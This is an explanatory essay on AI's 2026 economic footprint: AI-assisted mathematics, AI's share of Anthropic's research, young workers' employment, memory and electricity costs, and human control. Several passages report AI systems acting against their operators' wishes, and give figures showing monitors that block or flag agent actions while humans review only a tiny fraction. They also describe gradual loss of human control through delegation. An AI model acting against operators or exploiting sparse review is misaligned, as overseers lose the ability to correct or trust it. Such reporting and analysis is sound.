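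Alpöge steered the search for the proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No version exists that a person could read. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

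People can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true without understanding why and without having to trust Claude. Most advice is harder to check. For example, no program could confirm that a plan for running a hospital was good.

Machines also beat specialists at some engineering tasks. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that in a test of speeding up code, Claude achieved a 52-fold improvement, while skilled people achieved a fourfold one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI, that the length of task AI can reliably finish alone now doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

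People still seem better at deciding which problems are worth working on. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude looked at records of real research sessions in which the researcher had gone on to take a wrong turn, and proposed the next step. Its choice was better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Because the experiment used only sessions where the researcher went wrong, Claude might still do worse than people in ordinary sessions. Anthropic also said that Claude had not yet shown the judgement to choose the most important problems.

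People also do nearly all the manual work in unfamiliar places. A robot can weld the same joint on ten thousand car bodies, but a plumber has to deal with a different arrangement of pipes under every sink. Moravec imagined robots' bodies and minds improving together, but so far the minds are well ahead.

### How much AI research AI does

An intelligence explosion requires machines to take over the design of better machines. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how far this had gone in its laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

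Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A separate copy of Claude graded the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

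By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and no task was fully autonomous. Claude was judging its own contribution, however, and may have overrated it or missed in-person conversations where researchers decided what to try. These errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, provided Anthropic used the same method both times.

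The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is compatible with Claude doing 26 per cent of the work. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time, including the time people spend checking its output. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that shortages of energy and chips could also slow progress. Hanson argued similarly in 2008 that other things get harder as one part improves.

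### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In August 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used its records to show a relative decline in employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. The latest update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026.

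The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, then divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). In July 2025 this gap was 15 per cent.

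Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and fewer young workers left exposed jobs than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. In Hanson's terms, AI seems to be substituting for some workers while complementing others.

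Pay has hardly moved so far, and employers seem to be offering fewer jobs instead. Wage models in Hanson's tradition predict a different response, in which people compete with cheap machines by accepting lower pay. The data cover only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses, and wages often adjust slowly.

### How strong is the evidence?

Critics have offered several explanations that don't involve AI. One is rising interest rates, which made hiring more expensive from 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for them changed almost nothing. Leaving out technology companies and computer jobs also made little difference. Lambert and Schindler argued in 2026 that remote work explains much of the pattern because beginners are harder to train when they work from home. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap between the most and least exposed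 fifths from about 18 percentage points to 15.

Education matters more, because exposed jobs employ more graduates. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to about 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In a second sample, it reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The adjustment is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. But degrees also teach the written, standardised knowledge that language models are best at, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect.

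Frank and colleagues found in 2026 that prospects in occupations exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT was released. These occupations boomed during the pandemic because their workers could work from home, so some decline afterwards was to be expected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the relative position of young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. Of those points, 13 reversed the boom and the other 17 took these workers below their pre-pandemic position, which went on falling for more than three years.

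The most serious doubt about the payroll records is whether they represent the country, because they include too many large companies and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 per cent in the payroll data but only 2.2 per cent in a national survey by the Census Bureau, with a margin of error that includes zero. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to 2024, and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

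Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Together, the studies fit a real but still small effect, mainly on people trying to get their first job. Nothing in these data comes close to a fall in wages below subsistence. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent. But employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11 per cent in one, and payroll records can't show how people who were never hired are living.

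### The price of memory

Memory chips are the clearest case so far of AI taking something that other people wanted to buy. Supply agreements and AI orders now account for about half the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory, according to a December 2026 forecast by the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and 12.6 per cent in 2027.

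Part of the forecast decline has already happened. Smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier, a record fall, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

The rise in the average price overstates how much the prices of individual phones rose. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average goes up when cheap phones disappear, even if no price changes. Suppose a shop sells 100 phones at $150 and 100 at $600, for an average of $375. If it can get only 50 of the cheap ones next year, the average rises 20 per cent to $450, even though each phone's price stays the same. IDC also expects actual price increases of 10 to 30 per cent at every major brand.

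For people with little money, the drop in cheap phones matters more than the average. In much of the world, the owner of such a phone also uses it for banking and has no other computer. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones costing less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Shipments of Apple's phones, which are mostly expensive, should fall by only 2.8 per cent that year, while shipments of Android phones fall by 15.8 per cent. Data centres can pay more for memory than buyers of $150 phones can, which is Moravec's pricing-out on a small scale.

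But a memory shortage differs from a shortage of food or land, because people can keep an old phone for another year and companies can build more memory factories. Gangwar reports that IDC expects supply to improve in the second half of 2028, though new capacity will probably go to AI first. If supply catches up, this will have been an ordinary shortage, but if AI orders grow as fast as factory capacity, phone buyers could stay short of memory for much longer.

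### Electricity and household bills

Official figures on electricity use are older. In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds, estimated that American data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, up from 58 in 2014. That was 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, and the laboratory expected the share to be between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films.

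Machines therefore use a far smaller share of electricity than of memory, but even a small share can add a lot to costs where supply is tight. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States and holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of these payments for the year that began in June 2025. That is about $139 for each resident, although businesses pay part of it.

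Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that American states with faster growth in electricity demand had tended to see smaller price increases over the previous five years. A grid's poles and wires cost much the same however much electricity flows through them, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share of the cost as long as there is spare capacity. Once a region needs new power stations, the same customer can make everyone's electricity more expensive, and who pays depends on rules that governments set.

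### What machines still need from people

Butler expected machines to keep needing people for fuel, repairs and reproduction, and in 2026 they still do. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its newest model ships in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need about six months to install it. People also mine the copper, build the data centres, and connect them to the grid. AI now designs parts of chips and writes much of the software that runs on them, but it could not keep this supply chain going by itself.

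Repair is further along. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

In Lo and Zhao's example, machines lose their reason to help people once they can do about 6 per cent as much repair as people can. Whether they have reached that level depends on what counts as a repair. Meta's system was far past it in 2024 if restarts are counted as repairs. But a restart only moves the job to chips that still work, and a person has to replace the broken ones. Machines can still do very little for themselves after a long power cut or a fire, when there are no working chips to move to.

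Some AI agents already trade cryptocurrency and carry out other transactions on their own, according to BeInCrypto. A cryptocurrency account needs only a secret key, whereas a bank requires its customers to have a legal identity, which no AI system has. Other agents use accounts that belong to the person or company they work for.

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It gave too many discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and lost money. A later version of the experiment, with newer models, did better. An agent that made a steady profit could, in principle, pay for the servers it runs on, which would make it a full competitor, though it would still rely on whoever kept those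 servers working.

Some AI systems have also acted against their operators' wishes, both in tests and in ordinary use.

### Who is competing?

In the cases with good figures, people are competing with companies owned by other people, not with machines that decided to acquire memory or take jobs. When data centres drive up the price of memory, phone buyers pay more and chip makers' shareholders gain. When an employer stops hiring junior programmers, its owners keep the money that would have gone to their salaries.

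Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader version of this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, as they have with electricity and the internet. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and think a system gets it only when somebody connects it to money, machinery or authority. They expect organisations to make these connections slowly, and people to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI. They also expect companies to keep control of AI because a system that misbehaves is bad for business.

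O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it. In his view, the warnings make them look like indispensable guardians and turn questions about jobs, surveillance and corporate power into puzzles about imaginary minds. As a result, a warehouse worker monitored by an algorithm gets less attention than a machine that does not exist. He thinks regulation has followed the same pattern, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed its strictest duties on the developers of very large models.

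Some of this is persuasive. "Machines are taking our memory chips" makes the process sound inevitable, while "five companies have bought the memory chips" leads readers to ask whether the companies should have been allowed to. But an argument about who benefits from a forecast can't show that the forecast is wrong. Some earlier forecasters also had no AI company to promote, including Good and Butler, who was farming sheep when he wrote his letter. The executive order is an awkward example too, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared.

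The usual reply to both arguments is that people can delegate so much that their ownership means little. Anthropic's own figures give some idea of how this might look, with people in charge of a system but seeing very little of what it does. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review roughly the 50 most urgent of these, or one in 2,000.

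Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that managers have never seen most of what happens in a large company, and that Anthropic's staff can still change the monitors, retrain the agents or switch them off. This is true and a good reason to say that people are still the competitors in 2026, but it becomes less convincing as machines take over the choices that lead up to a decision. A director might sign an order for more chips because an AI system forecast the demand, compared the suppliers and drafted the contract. She made the decision if she could have refused and would have known when to. But if she signs whatever the system recommends, the company's purchases depend mostly on how the system works, even though all the company's shareholders are human. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that owners will lose control in this way while keeping their property.

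Owners may also have less choice than their legal powers suggest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants a way to temporarily slow or halt work on the most advanced AI so that society and safety research can catch up. Any company can stop its own work, but its competitors would carry on. Anthropic wants a pause that others could verify, which suggests that owners are under some of the same pressure as everybody else.
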